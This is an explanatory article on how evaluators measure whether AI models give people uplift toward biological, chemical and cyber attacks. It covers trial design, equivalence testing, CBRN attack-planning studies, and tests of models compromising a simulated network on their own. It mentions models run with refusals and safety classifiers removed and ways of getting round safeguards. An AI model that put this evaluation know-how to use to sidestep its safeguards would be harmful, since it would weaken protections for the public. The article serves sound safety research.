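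Active Site's trial had groups of 76 and 77 people, less than a fifth of the number needed to detect a doubling from 5%. It had planned for a much larger effect. Pilot work suggested that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 40% with them, and 75 people per group would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Experts and skilled forecasters the researchers surveyed expected 12% and 27%. Far fewer people completed the core tasks, especially because DNA assembly and virus production proved harder than the researchers had expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

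A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had the opposite problem, a task too easy to reveal much. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a harmless three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT and five with only the internet (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one without it. Even if ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The internet group did this well partly because staff helped people who got stuck.

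Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should give up formal tests and record in detail how people use the models. They noticed, for instance, that an earlier version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. Ten participants may be enough for observations like this, which can show developers where a model helps or misleads people. But developers can't use them to tell whether the number of people who succeed has doubled, which is how a threshold is usually defined.

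The 2026 guidelines instead recommend a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new claims about AI, a tenth of the usual rate, because early false positives can mislead a young field. This would raise the number of people needed per group from 430 to about 730. In tests for danger, though, missing a real effect is usually the worse mistake, and a stricter cut-off makes it more likely unless the trial is enlarged enough to compensate. Evaluators with limited money could accept more false alarms and follow up any positive result with a second trial. They can also learn more from the same number of people by choosing outcomes that are neither very rare nor nearly universal, such as progress through steps.

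### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

A non-significant result means that chance could explain the difference, not that the difference is small. In the Active Site trial, the interval for the main outcome runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the model group. As a ratio, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Models might have made novices about a quarter as likely to succeed or more than twice as likely, and it would have been hard to distinguish these effects with this trial.

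To show that uplift is small, evaluators need an equivalence test. Before the trial, they set a margin, the smallest uplift that would worry them. Afterwards, they check whether the upper end of the interval is below that margin. A full equivalence test also sets a lower limit, but only the upper limit matters for a dangerous task. The interval for Active Site's main result ends at 6.9 percentage points, so the result passes with a margin of 10 points but fails with a margin of 5, even though the model group did slightly worse than the internet group.

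Passing a strict test takes a large trial. Suppose the model makes no difference and 5% of each group succeed. To have an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below 5 percentage points, evaluators need about 300 people in each group. For a margin of 2 points, they need about 1,900. Even with the 2-point margin, a model that passes could raise the success rate from 5% to almost 7%, or about 1.4 times the starting rate.

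Evaluators have to base the margin on a judgement about harm and fix it before the trial, because once they have the results they can always find a margin that the trial passes. Few developers have named a figure. If a threshold refers only to "significant" or "material" help, the trial has no specific amount of help to rule out, so an inconclusive result can be mistaken for a reassuring one.

Active Site's summary describes the result as giving some confidence that the effect was not large, which the data support. METR is an organisation that tests AI models, and one of its researchers helped run the trial. It adds that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That change is reasonable because the trial makes a very large effect unlikely, provided that these people don't read the result as evidence of no effect.

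### Amazon's test of creating and improving plans

Amazon set its standard for "material" uplift in advance. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an unreleased model on planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Most of the 527 participants had taken at least one university-level course in the relevant subject but had no degree in it. Each played an invented attacker with a fixed budget and wrote a plan. The goal was to cause at least 100 casualties in the chemical, biological and radiological domains, and to steal and smuggle material in the nuclear domain.

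The researchers divided the people in each domain into three groups of between 35 and 49.

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Writes a plan using only the internet | Improves the same plan with the model |
| Control only | Writes a plan using only the internet | Does not take part |
| Treatment only | Writes a plan with the model | Does not take part |

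They measured help with creating a plan by comparing the treatment-only group's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. They measured help with improving a plan by comparing the crossover group's plans before and after that group used the model. A model might be good at giving a beginner a start but poor at finding the flaws in an existing plan, or the reverse. In at least one domain, the two effects did go in opposite directions.

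Technical and operational experts scored each part of a plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Facilitators removed phrases that could reveal this, such as "the LLM told me". Four experts graded every plan, and another joined when they disagreed widely. The researchers counted uplift as material if, on any one measure, the model raised scores by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. It had to meet both conditions for creating plans and for improving them. The researchers also tightened the significance test to account for the number of measures, because with enough measures, one will usually look significant by chance.

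Three further criteria applied only to work done with the model. Experts had to rate at least 10% of it as expert-level instruction, at least 70% of it had to contain technical instructions, and the plans' estimated chance of working had to exceed the share of real plots that got that far. Gupta and colleagues declare a threshold crossed only when a model meets every criterion.

| Domain | Material uplift | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery | Historical share it had to reach |
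|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The chemical and radiological results show why a comparison group is necessary. Experts rated the model's instructions about equally highly in both domains, but only the radiological plans people wrote with the model were clearly better than what they could write with the internet. These gains were clearest in the technical quality of plans that people created from scratch. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds in a second round of tests.

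The crossover group had four more hours as well as the model, so comparing its improved plans with the originals doesn't isolate the model's effect. People who return to a plan the next day often improve it without help. Amazon could have separated the two effects by bringing the control-only group back to revise its plans with only the internet. The researchers call the study a randomised trial and tried to give each group a similar mix of experience with language models, but they don't describe how they randomly assigned participants to groups.

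The rule is so strict that it could miss a dangerous model. A model that greatly helped people create plans but did not improve existing ones would not count as providing material uplift. The three "no" verdicts are failures to detect uplift, and no equivalence test supports them, so the biological result doesn't establish that the model gives novices no help. It is still stronger evidence than was available two years earlier, when a RAND study of 15 teams also found no significant difference in biological attack plans.

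### How trials go wrong

A well-planned trial can still mislead if its conditions differ from what the evaluators intended, most obviously when people in the comparison group use AI anyway. If a fifth of the people without the model in the running example secretly use it, and do as well as those who have it, their group's success rate rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The measured gain falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the uplift ratio falls from 6 to 3. Network logs, screen recordings and anonymous exit surveys can reveal such use. In the Active Site trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. AI use is much harder to police when people take part from home on their own computers.

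Refusals also shrink the measured effect. If a model declines to help with half the task, a trial measures the model and its safeguards together. This is the right way to judge a product whose safeguards attackers can't get round, but it understates what the model could do for someone who steals it or tricks it into answering. Evaluators can check the chat logs to see how often the model refused. They can avoid the problem by using a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals removed, or by choosing harmless tasks that the model has no reason to refuse. Active Site used harmless tasks and also had the developers' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off.

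Participants may get less help from a model than it could give. The effort and skill people put into drawing out a model's abilities is called elicitation, and weak elicitation is hard to detect from success rates alone. One sign is that people don't use helpful features. In Active Site's model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. A stronger sign is that the model does better alone than people do with its help. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often happened on computer-based tasks. METR points out that outsiders may also spend months building tools that make a model more useful, and a trial run at the model's release can't include those tools.

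Low motivation is harder to correct for, because volunteers have less at stake than someone who has decided to do harm. It shows in missed sessions, idle time and early departures. Active Site paid people by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. But it also forbade them to study the subject at home, which a determined attacker would do. Low motivation could raise or lower measured uplift, because a more determined person would ask the model more questions but would also search the internet more thoroughly without it. According to the guidelines, access to AI may itself make people more willing to work, so evaluators should log effort in both groups and check whether the model group simply spent longer on the task.

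Safe tasks are usually easier than the dangerous ones they stand in for. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials, and did each task separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. Such a trial overstates the model's contribution to the whole project if models help mainly with the parts that remain, and understates it if they help mainly with obtaining materials or planning. A task that is too easy also leaves little room for improvement. If 80% of people succeed without the model, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points. A very high success rate in the comparison group, as at Los Alamos, therefore suggests that the task may be too easy. Experts in the real task can identify which of its obstacles the stand-in has removed. Amazon's study left out the hands-on work, so its experts could only estimate whether a plan would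 succeed.

Models also improve faster than researchers can run trials. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's eight weeks. Participants received two of them partway through, one only four days before the end, so the result describes a changing mixture of models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026. By November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reported from the trial's transcripts that the 2025 models had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The trial's estimate of uplift is therefore a poor guide to current models. Its measurement of the internet group remains more useful, because it shows how rarely novices complete such work without AI, and researchers can use that figure to decide how large later trials should be.

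METR doesn't think developers can run a trial like this before every release, because they often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it. It proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each model still predict what people can do. This plan works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but METR considers skilled staff the greater constraint, because four people had to work on it for more than a year. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be harder still, since experts are hard to recruit and success on a new problem is hard to define. Because safeguards also take months to build, METR advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

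## Testing the model alone to see what the person adds

Active Site and Amazon compared people who had a model with people who didn't. In the running example, a trial like theirs would find success rates of 0.60 with the model and 0.10 without it. People might reach 0.60 by working with the model and correcting its mistakes, or by typing in the question and submitting the reply unchanged. The success rates would be the same in both cases, so evaluators need a third condition in which the model attempts the task alone.

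### Three conditions

Evaluators who run all three conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend can calculate both the uplift ratio and the synergy ratio, which is joint performance divided by that of the person or the model alone, whichever is better. In the joint condition, people should use the model through the interface they would have in real life.

Suppose, as before, that people succeed in 10% of attempts without the model and 60% with it, but that the model's success rate on its own could be any of three values.

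| Model alone | Uplift ratio | Synergy ratio | What people add to the model's solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 0.8 | −0.15 |

A two-group trial would give an uplift ratio of 6 in every row. But in the first row (the running example), people double the model's success rate. In the second they add nothing on average, and in the third they would have done better by copying the model's answers.

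People can get a synergy ratio of 1 without copying the model's answers, if they correct some of its failures and spoil an equal number of its successes. To measure copying, evaluators can check how often people handed in the model's first answer unchanged.

The result of testing the model alone can change what a developer should do. If people contribute a lot, skilled users may be much more dangerous than novices, and a trial with novices won't show it. If people only pass on the model's answer, anyone who can type the question is about equally dangerous, so the developer can learn most of what it needs by running the model alone, which costs far less than recruiting people.

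The comparison is fair only if the model working alone gets the same tasks, tools, time and graders as the people who use it. If it has fewer tools than they do, people will get credit for what the tools did, and if it has more, people will seem to add less than they do. Two studies of biology tasks break this rule in opposite directions.

### Novices and models on biology problems

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The researchers randomly assigned each of the other 47, who could program, to one of these two conditions, usually for a single longer task. People with models could choose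 among several leading ones from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices with models scored 0.277 and those without scored 0.051, an uplift ratio of 5.4. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 0.413 and 0.104, a ratio of 4.0. Novices with models also beat the experts, who scored 0.222 and 0.310 on the two tests, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes.

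Across all the tests, Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is better read as a ratio of odds, where the odds are correct answers divided by incorrect ones. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it about 3.5 times as high.

Novices and models therefore look like a strong team until their scores are set beside those of models working alone.

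| Test | Novices with models | Models alone | Synergy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 1.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 | 0.5 |
| LAB-Bench (practical research questions) | 0.422 | 0.605 | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 0.278 | 0.107 (average model) | 2.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model) | 1.3 |

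The ratios for Humanity's Last Exam are based on the assumption that novices without models scored lower than the models did. On the molecular biology questions, novices with models scored about half as well as a model alone. They still outscored novices with only the internet, but would have scored higher by submitting a good model's answers.

Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest case of people adding something, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions. But a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on this test early. Participants also had several models, the internet and up to four hours per question, while the models working alone answered from a plain prompt. With only 18 questions, any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

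Refusals can also make the person's contribution look larger than it is. On a long virology design task, novices with models outscored the average model working alone. But two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero. The novices were also given a key scientific paper that the models had to find. Novices without a model scored slightly higher than those with one (0.582 against 0.534), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

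Using the best model's score instead of the average also halves the synergy ratio on Humanity's Last Exam. The average roughly shows what someone gets by picking a model at random, but attackers can look up which models score best. The best model's score is therefore more useful for judging danger, although it slightly overstates that model's ability because the model is chosen after seeing the results.

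### Mythos Preview on a virology protocol

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a trial on a harder task. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in weapons or biodefence, were asked to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus by a published method. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Each participant had 16 hours, and those with Mythos Preview used a helpful-only version.

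| Group | Size | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

A control group of six biologists with only the internet wrote significantly worse protocols than the group with Mythos Preview. The biologists who used the model avoided an average of 13.7 of the 18 failures, about as many as the model alone, which avoided 14.0. This gives a synergy ratio of 0.98. If only complete success counts, the ratio can't be calculated, because neither the model nor any biologist wrote a protocol without critical failures.

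Anthropic gave the model more tools in its solo runs than the biologists had, to see whether better tools would make up for weaknesses in how people used it. The extra tools could explain the model's small lead.

Chance could also explain the difference. The reported ranges suggest that individual results typically differed from their group's average by about one failure. On that assumption, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.4 fewer failures for the model alone to 0.8 more. Anthropic would need about 175 biologists and 175 runs of the model alone to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3. The results for the two older models are another reason for caution. Biologists using Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than those using its predecessor, perhaps because they had three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours, or because of luck.

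Even with such small groups, the gap of 2.3 failures between the biologists with Mythos Preview and those with Opus 4.6 is hard to explain by chance alone. The trial also makes it unlikely that biologists like these would, on average, reduce the failures in the model's solo protocols by two or more. It can't show whether they help slightly, harm slightly or make no difference.

Averages are also of little use for judging the most capable attackers. The best-performing biologist with Mythos Preview made two critical failures, while every solo run made at least three. A few people may be able to improve on the model, but 12 biologists also had more chances than five solo runs to produce an unusually good result. Evaluators could test this by adding more solo runs, since running a model 50 times is far easier than recruiting 50 biologists.

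### When people make the result worse

When a model does better alone than with a person, the person's contribution is negative. One explanation is that the people tested used the model badly. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to classify participants' written comments. About 81% of the novices with models had asked for direct answers, 83% had tried to check what the models told them, and 52% were unsure which model to believe. A novice who checks an answer but can't judge the evidence may replace a right answer with a wrong one. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

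The other explanation is that a person no longer has anything to add on that task. Coaching can help show which explanation is right. Suppose the model succeeds in 75% of attempts alone and people with it succeed in 60%. If coached people reach 75%, they may only have learned to leave the model's answers alone. If they reach 85%, they had something to add but hadn't known how to use it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that, where possible, a single study vary participants' training, the tools around the model and the computing power it can use.

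Evaluators can act on the result before settling this. An attacker who finds out that copying works better can start copying immediately. On written tasks, evaluators should therefore take the higher of the joint and solo scores as the level people can reach with the model. On the molecular biology test, that would be 0.492, almost twice the 0.253 that a two-group trial would report.

Newer models make the second explanation more likely for written questions. Mythos Preview alone scored 0.574 on virology questions from the test where novices with 2025 models scored 0.277. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model outscored every human expert on each of four knowledge tests. SecureBio's later *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the newer model was still highly capable but showed no distinct further jump. A model that outscores an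 expert may still make mistakes the expert would catch, so these results don't show whether experts could add anything.

Experts clearly added something on a more open-ended task. Anthropic asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophic biological scenario using Mythos Preview, and also had the model attempt it alone. Every plan had critical shortcomings. Specialists in fields such as virology and biodefence, however, could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. But Anthropic also assumes that specialists could find a workable route without the model, so the result is better evidence of what specialists add than of what the model adds.

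### Work that needs hands

A chatbot can't handle laboratory samples, so its solo success rate on Active Site's hands-on tasks would be zero. The person is then always the better of the two working alone, so the synergy ratio equals the uplift ratio. A model with a solo score of zero may still be useful, because it may give a struggling novice the exact next step.

Evaluators can test that knowledge separately. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw results from routine experiments. A high score would mean that a model can often work out what an experiment shows, including when it has failed. Evaluators would need a hands-on trial to learn whether a novice could then fix the problem.

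Laboratory robots could raise the solo rate above zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much of a laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out in simulation. According to the passages quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its own work. It had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without human guidance once it had started. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory.

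The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few attackers would have. Real equipment may also fail in ways the simulation leaves out. OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would count as concerning uplift, and the usual definition doesn't help much because the test has no person whose performance could rise. OpenAI would first have to choose a comparison, such as trained staff in the same facility or an amateur with access to one.

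### When the model needs no help

Models can already complete some computer attacks alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the count for GPT-6.2 Astra as 12 runs out of 12. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in a row would be unlikely if the model's true success rate under those conditions were below about 78%, though they don't prove that it always succeeds.

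When a model nearly always succeeds alone, the synergy ratio can't rise much above 1, because a success rate can't exceed 100%. The uplift ratio can still be very large. A novice who would break into such a network in 1% of attempts without the model could have an uplift ratio close to 100 just by starting the model and waiting. Evaluators don't need a trial with novices to discover that. They learn more by asking how many attacks someone could afford to launch and how often real defences would stop them.

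Even a modest solo success rate can be dangerous if attempts are easy to repeat. In the running example, the model succeeds in 30% of attempts alone and 60% with a person. If attempts are independent, three solo attempts have a 66% chance of producing at least one success, slightly better than a single attempt with a person's help. An attacker can exploit this more easily in a break-in, where success is obvious, than with a weapon plan, where someone has to recognise which of the three plans would work.

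### What people still do when the model works "alone"

In the network test, the institute's staff chose the target and the goal, provided the computing power and turned off the model's safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. "Alone" here therefore means that nobody helped the model after the run began.

Some of this preparation would be easy for an attacker, such as stating a goal in one sentence. Other parts could be as hard as the attack itself, such as obtaining a model without safeguards or gaining a first foothold in a well-defended company. If evaluators supplied the hard parts, a perfect solo score is weak evidence of how many people could carry out the whole attack.

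Evaluators also contribute expertise to a solo test before it starts. For its automated biology tests, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview specialised tools, studied where the model failed and rewrote its instructions to fix the problems. This is good practice for finding the most a model can do, but the "model alone" score then partly reflects expert human work. A novice who gives the same model a one-line request may get much less from it.

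Evaluators can measure how much this preparation matters by changing one part of it at a time. They could repeat the network test without the head start, or with a security team trying to stop the attack. They could also ask novices to choose the tools and write the instructions, then let the model work alone. If the model succeeded in all 12 runs that experts prepared but only 6 of 12 that novices prepared, the experts' preparation would appear to account for half of those 12 successes, even though nobody intervened during the runs.

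## Removing or replacing the model's part in a recorded session

A trial can show that access to a model helped without showing which of the model's answers made the difference. In the running example, people with the model succeed in 60% of attempts, and each attempt leaves a log of the messages between person and model. Most answers in a log may have told the person things they already knew or would have found within minutes, while one got them past a mistake that would have ended the attempt. A developer that can identify that answer knows what its safeguards have to block and can test its next model at the same point.

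Evaluators can look for such answers by removing or replacing parts of a session. They can also leave the session unchanged and trace where the attempt went wrong.

| Procedure | What stays fixed | What can change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one of the model's answers and let the session continue | Everything before the deleted answer | Everything after it | The effect of that answer |
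| Put the recorded prompts to another model | The person's messages | The model's answers | The difference in the quality of advice |
| Remove the person's hints and rerun | The task, the model and its tools | Everything the model does without the hints | What the hints added |
| Trace each attempt to the step where it failed | The whole record | Nothing | Where attempts stopped |

### Deleting one of the model's answers

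Suppose one of the successful sessions in the running example has 12 exchanges, and in the ninth the model points out an error in the person's plan. Evaluators copy the session through the person's ninth message, leave out the model's reply, and let the work continue. Graders then score the result without knowing which version produced it.

Somebody has to play the participant from that point on. The original participant can't, because they remember the answer. New participants with the same background can read the log and take over, which is realistic but costs almost as much as a trial. A language model imitating the participant is far cheaper, but it may spot an error that a novice would have missed. Evaluators could also reuse the participant's remaining messages, but these often reveal the deleted answer. If the participant thanks the model in the tenth message for catching a wrong quantity,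 the model can infer what it is supposed to have said.

Evaluators need several runs with the answer deleted and several with it kept, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose 18 of 20 runs succeed with the ninth answer kept, and 12 of 20 succeed with it deleted. The answer then raised the chance of success from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 percentage points. If evaluators skipped the runs with the answer kept, they would compare the 60% with the original session, which counts as 100% because it succeeded. That would put the gain at 40 points, which is too high because a session picked for its success probably succeeded partly by luck.

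Twenty runs of each version are also too few. By the sample-size formula for trials, evaluators need about 29 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 90%. Extra runs of this session can't show whether the same kind of answer mattered in other sessions, so evaluators studying the model in general should sample many sessions.

The result also depends on what replaces the deleted answer. If nothing does, the runs compare the answer with no help at that point. Giving the person half an hour with a search engine instead compares the answer with ordinary tools, which is much closer to what uplift means.

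### Changing the model or removing the hints

To replace the model, evaluators give another model the recorded conversation up to each prompt and collect several answers, which graders check for correctness. Using a weaker model shows how much the original added to what people could already get elsewhere. Evaluators can also use a newer model to see whether an old trial's results still apply to the models on sale.

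This procedure measures the quality of the model's advice, not whether the person would succeed with it. The person's tenth message was a response to the old model's ninth answer, and a better ninth answer might have led to a different question or made further questions unnecessary. So evaluators can't give a new model the whole list of old prompts and treat the result as a session that could have happened. They can score each answer separately, then use new participants to test whether better answers lead to more successes.

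Evaluators can use the same approach to measure the person's contribution. In a session where the model did most of the work, the person may have supplied a missing fact, chosen between two approaches, or warned that a result looked wrong. Evaluators remove these hints, keep the task, the model and its tools the same, and let the model continue. If they remove all of the person's input after the opening request, the model works alone, and the success rate in the running example should fall from 0.60 to about 0.30. Removing one kind of hint at a time shows where that loss comes from. If the rate is 0.55 without the facts and 0.35 without the warnings, the people mattered mainly because they noticed when the model had made a mistake.

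Even a message with no technical content can be a hint. A person who writes "are you sure?" only after wrong answers is telling the model which answers are wrong. Evaluators can test this by sending the same question after every answer, right or wrong. If the model still succeeds 60% of the time, it needed prompting to check its work but did not need a person to judge which answers were wrong.

Usage data from Claude Code, a tool in which a model writes and runs software for its user, suggest that noticing errors is a large part of what people contribute. Anthropic found that users who knew the subject of their project succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings, while coding skill made less difference. These users chose their own projects, so their tasks may have differed from other people's. Rerunning the same tasks without the users' hints would avoid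 that problem.

### Where attempts failed in the Active Site trial

In the Active Site trial, models gave novices no clear advantage overall. Some readers took this as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. To explain the result, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants did, and read their conversations with the models.

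They began with the DNA assembly task, the only one on which the model group did worse. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17 fragments and pick a method for joining them. A model with enough context should have been able to help, because the choice required only a close reading of the sequences. Nobody could complete the task without choosing correctly, and participants recorded in their notebooks what they had used.

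Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the trial's original coding counted 56 of them as passing this step because they requested the correct ones. Only 12 of the 56 went on to produce the right DNA. Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. The original coding therefore made it look as though the other 44 had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it. To correct this, Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person by their last attempt, as recorded in the notebook.

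| Stage | People, original coding | People, recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to the models | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | Not coded | 29 |
| Produced the right DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate in the hands-on work | 12 of 56 (21%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The number of successes is the same in both columns, but the recoding changed the reasons assigned to the failures. Forty-eight people requested materials and failed. The original coding attributed 4 of these failures to the choice of fragments and 44 to hands-on work. The recoding classified 31 people as having used fragments or a method that could not have worked, and only 17 as having failed with a workable combination.

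The 41% figure is uncertain. With only 29 people, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit on the hands-on success rate, because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with the right materials. People who choose well may also be more careful at the bench. Participants could try as often as they liked, so using the last attempt can also misclassify them. Someone who failed in the laboratory with the right fragments and then switched to wrong ones would count as having chosen badly, and someone who found the right combination in the final week would count as a hands-on failure, though they may only have run out of time.

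A rough calculation suggests that correct advice on this one decision could have turned the model group's slight disadvantage (16% success, compared with 18% in the internet group) into an advantage. If the 31 had all used a workable combination and then succeeded as often as the 29, about 13 more people would have completed the task. The model group's success rate would then have been about 32%, a clear gain. If the 31 had been only half as good at the hands-on work as the 29, the rate would have been about 24%, a gain too small for a trial of this size to detect.

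The recoding alone doesn't show that the models were to blame for the wrong choices, because a participant could have misread or ignored good advice. The transcripts provide that evidence, because they record the models giving wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had also noticed wrong advice on a task that required the models to analyse sequences. The model group was ahead at every recorded step of the assembly task except the last, as one would expect if people moved quickly towards building the wrong thing.

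Recoding the internet group's notebooks in the same way would strengthen the case. If people without models chose the wrong fragments just as often, the models failed to help with a hard decision, but if those people chose better, the models did harm. The two groups' similar rates of correct requests can't show which is true, because they are based on coding that turned out to be too generous.

### What newer models and unskilled hands would change

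Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from mid-2025 handled badly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Novices often don't know which details a model needs, so a test that used prompts written by specialists would have missed this weakness. Real logs contain the vague and incomplete questions that people actually ask, so they are better for comparing models than clearly written exam questions. But the logs can't show how many people would succeed in a new trial, because the recorded novices never had the chance to act on the newer models' answers.

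Whether failures come from missing tacit knowledge or from bad advice also matters for policy. The SecureBio and RAND researchers, quoted by Turner (2026) in *November 2026 links*, argue that if tacit knowledge were an insurmountable barrier, biosecurity work should focus more on insiders with laboratory skills and on AI agents that misuse contract laboratories. If bad advice is the main obstacle, it shrinks as models improve.

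SecureBio had argued a week earlier that tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, separate basic skills from expert judgement. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

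The recoded results support part of this argument. At least 12 novices learned enough in eight weeks to complete the assembly, and the trial's 39 four-hour sessions add up to only about four weeks of full-time work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also reports signs that models gave modest help on tasks involving tacit knowledge. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable combination still failed, so a lack of hands-on skill or time remained an obstacle for most of those who had got past the bad advice. These results also come from a single task in a well-equipped laboratory.

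### Judging contributions by reading the log

Reruns take time and money, and are often impossible for hands-on work. Reading the log and judging who contributed what is cheaper. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) automated this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* with COTRACE, a system that uses language models as the judges.

COTRACE divides each goal into an outcome, such as a plan for a day in New York, and a set of requirements that someone could check one by one, such as a rest stop after lunch. It then splits every message into small actions and labels each as shaping the goal, carrying out work, or something else. For each requirement, a judge decides whether earlier actions led to it directly, indirectly or not at all, and the system turns these decisions into influence scores. A speaker's contribution to a requirement in a given role is

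M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r),

where I(a → r) is the influence of action a on requirement r, and the sum covers all the actions that speaker p made in role ρ. In manual checks on sampled conversations, the system's labels were more than 90% accurate.

Kim and colleagues applied COTRACE to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Models accounted for 11% to 26% of the goal-shaping and 96% to 99% of the execution, depending on the type of task. They rarely set the overall aim but supplied many of the detailed requirements, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than users did. Anthropic describes a similar division of labour in Claude Code, where people decide what to build and the model decides how.

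The 11% to 26% doesn't measure the model's share of a dangerous result. Someone who asks for a working plan and gets one has done nearly all the goal-shaping, even if they could never have written the plan. In the running example, the person might be credited with 90% of the goal-shaping in every session while the model raises the success rate from 0.10 to 0.60.

The results for autonomous agents also show that a model can do more of the work and score lower on goal-shaping. In data analysis, models in ordinary chat created 47% of the requirements, while models working as agents created under 6%. In academic writing, the figures were 33% and 5%. The chat and agent data came from different sets of users, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

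The score may also miss some of the model's influence on the user's goals. Kim and colleagues examined 30 requirements that users had added under a model's indirect influence. They found that 60% followed a draft or other piece of work from the model, which the user saw and then realised what else they wanted. The formula counts writing a draft on request as carrying out work, so the draft's influence may not appear in the goal-shaping share.

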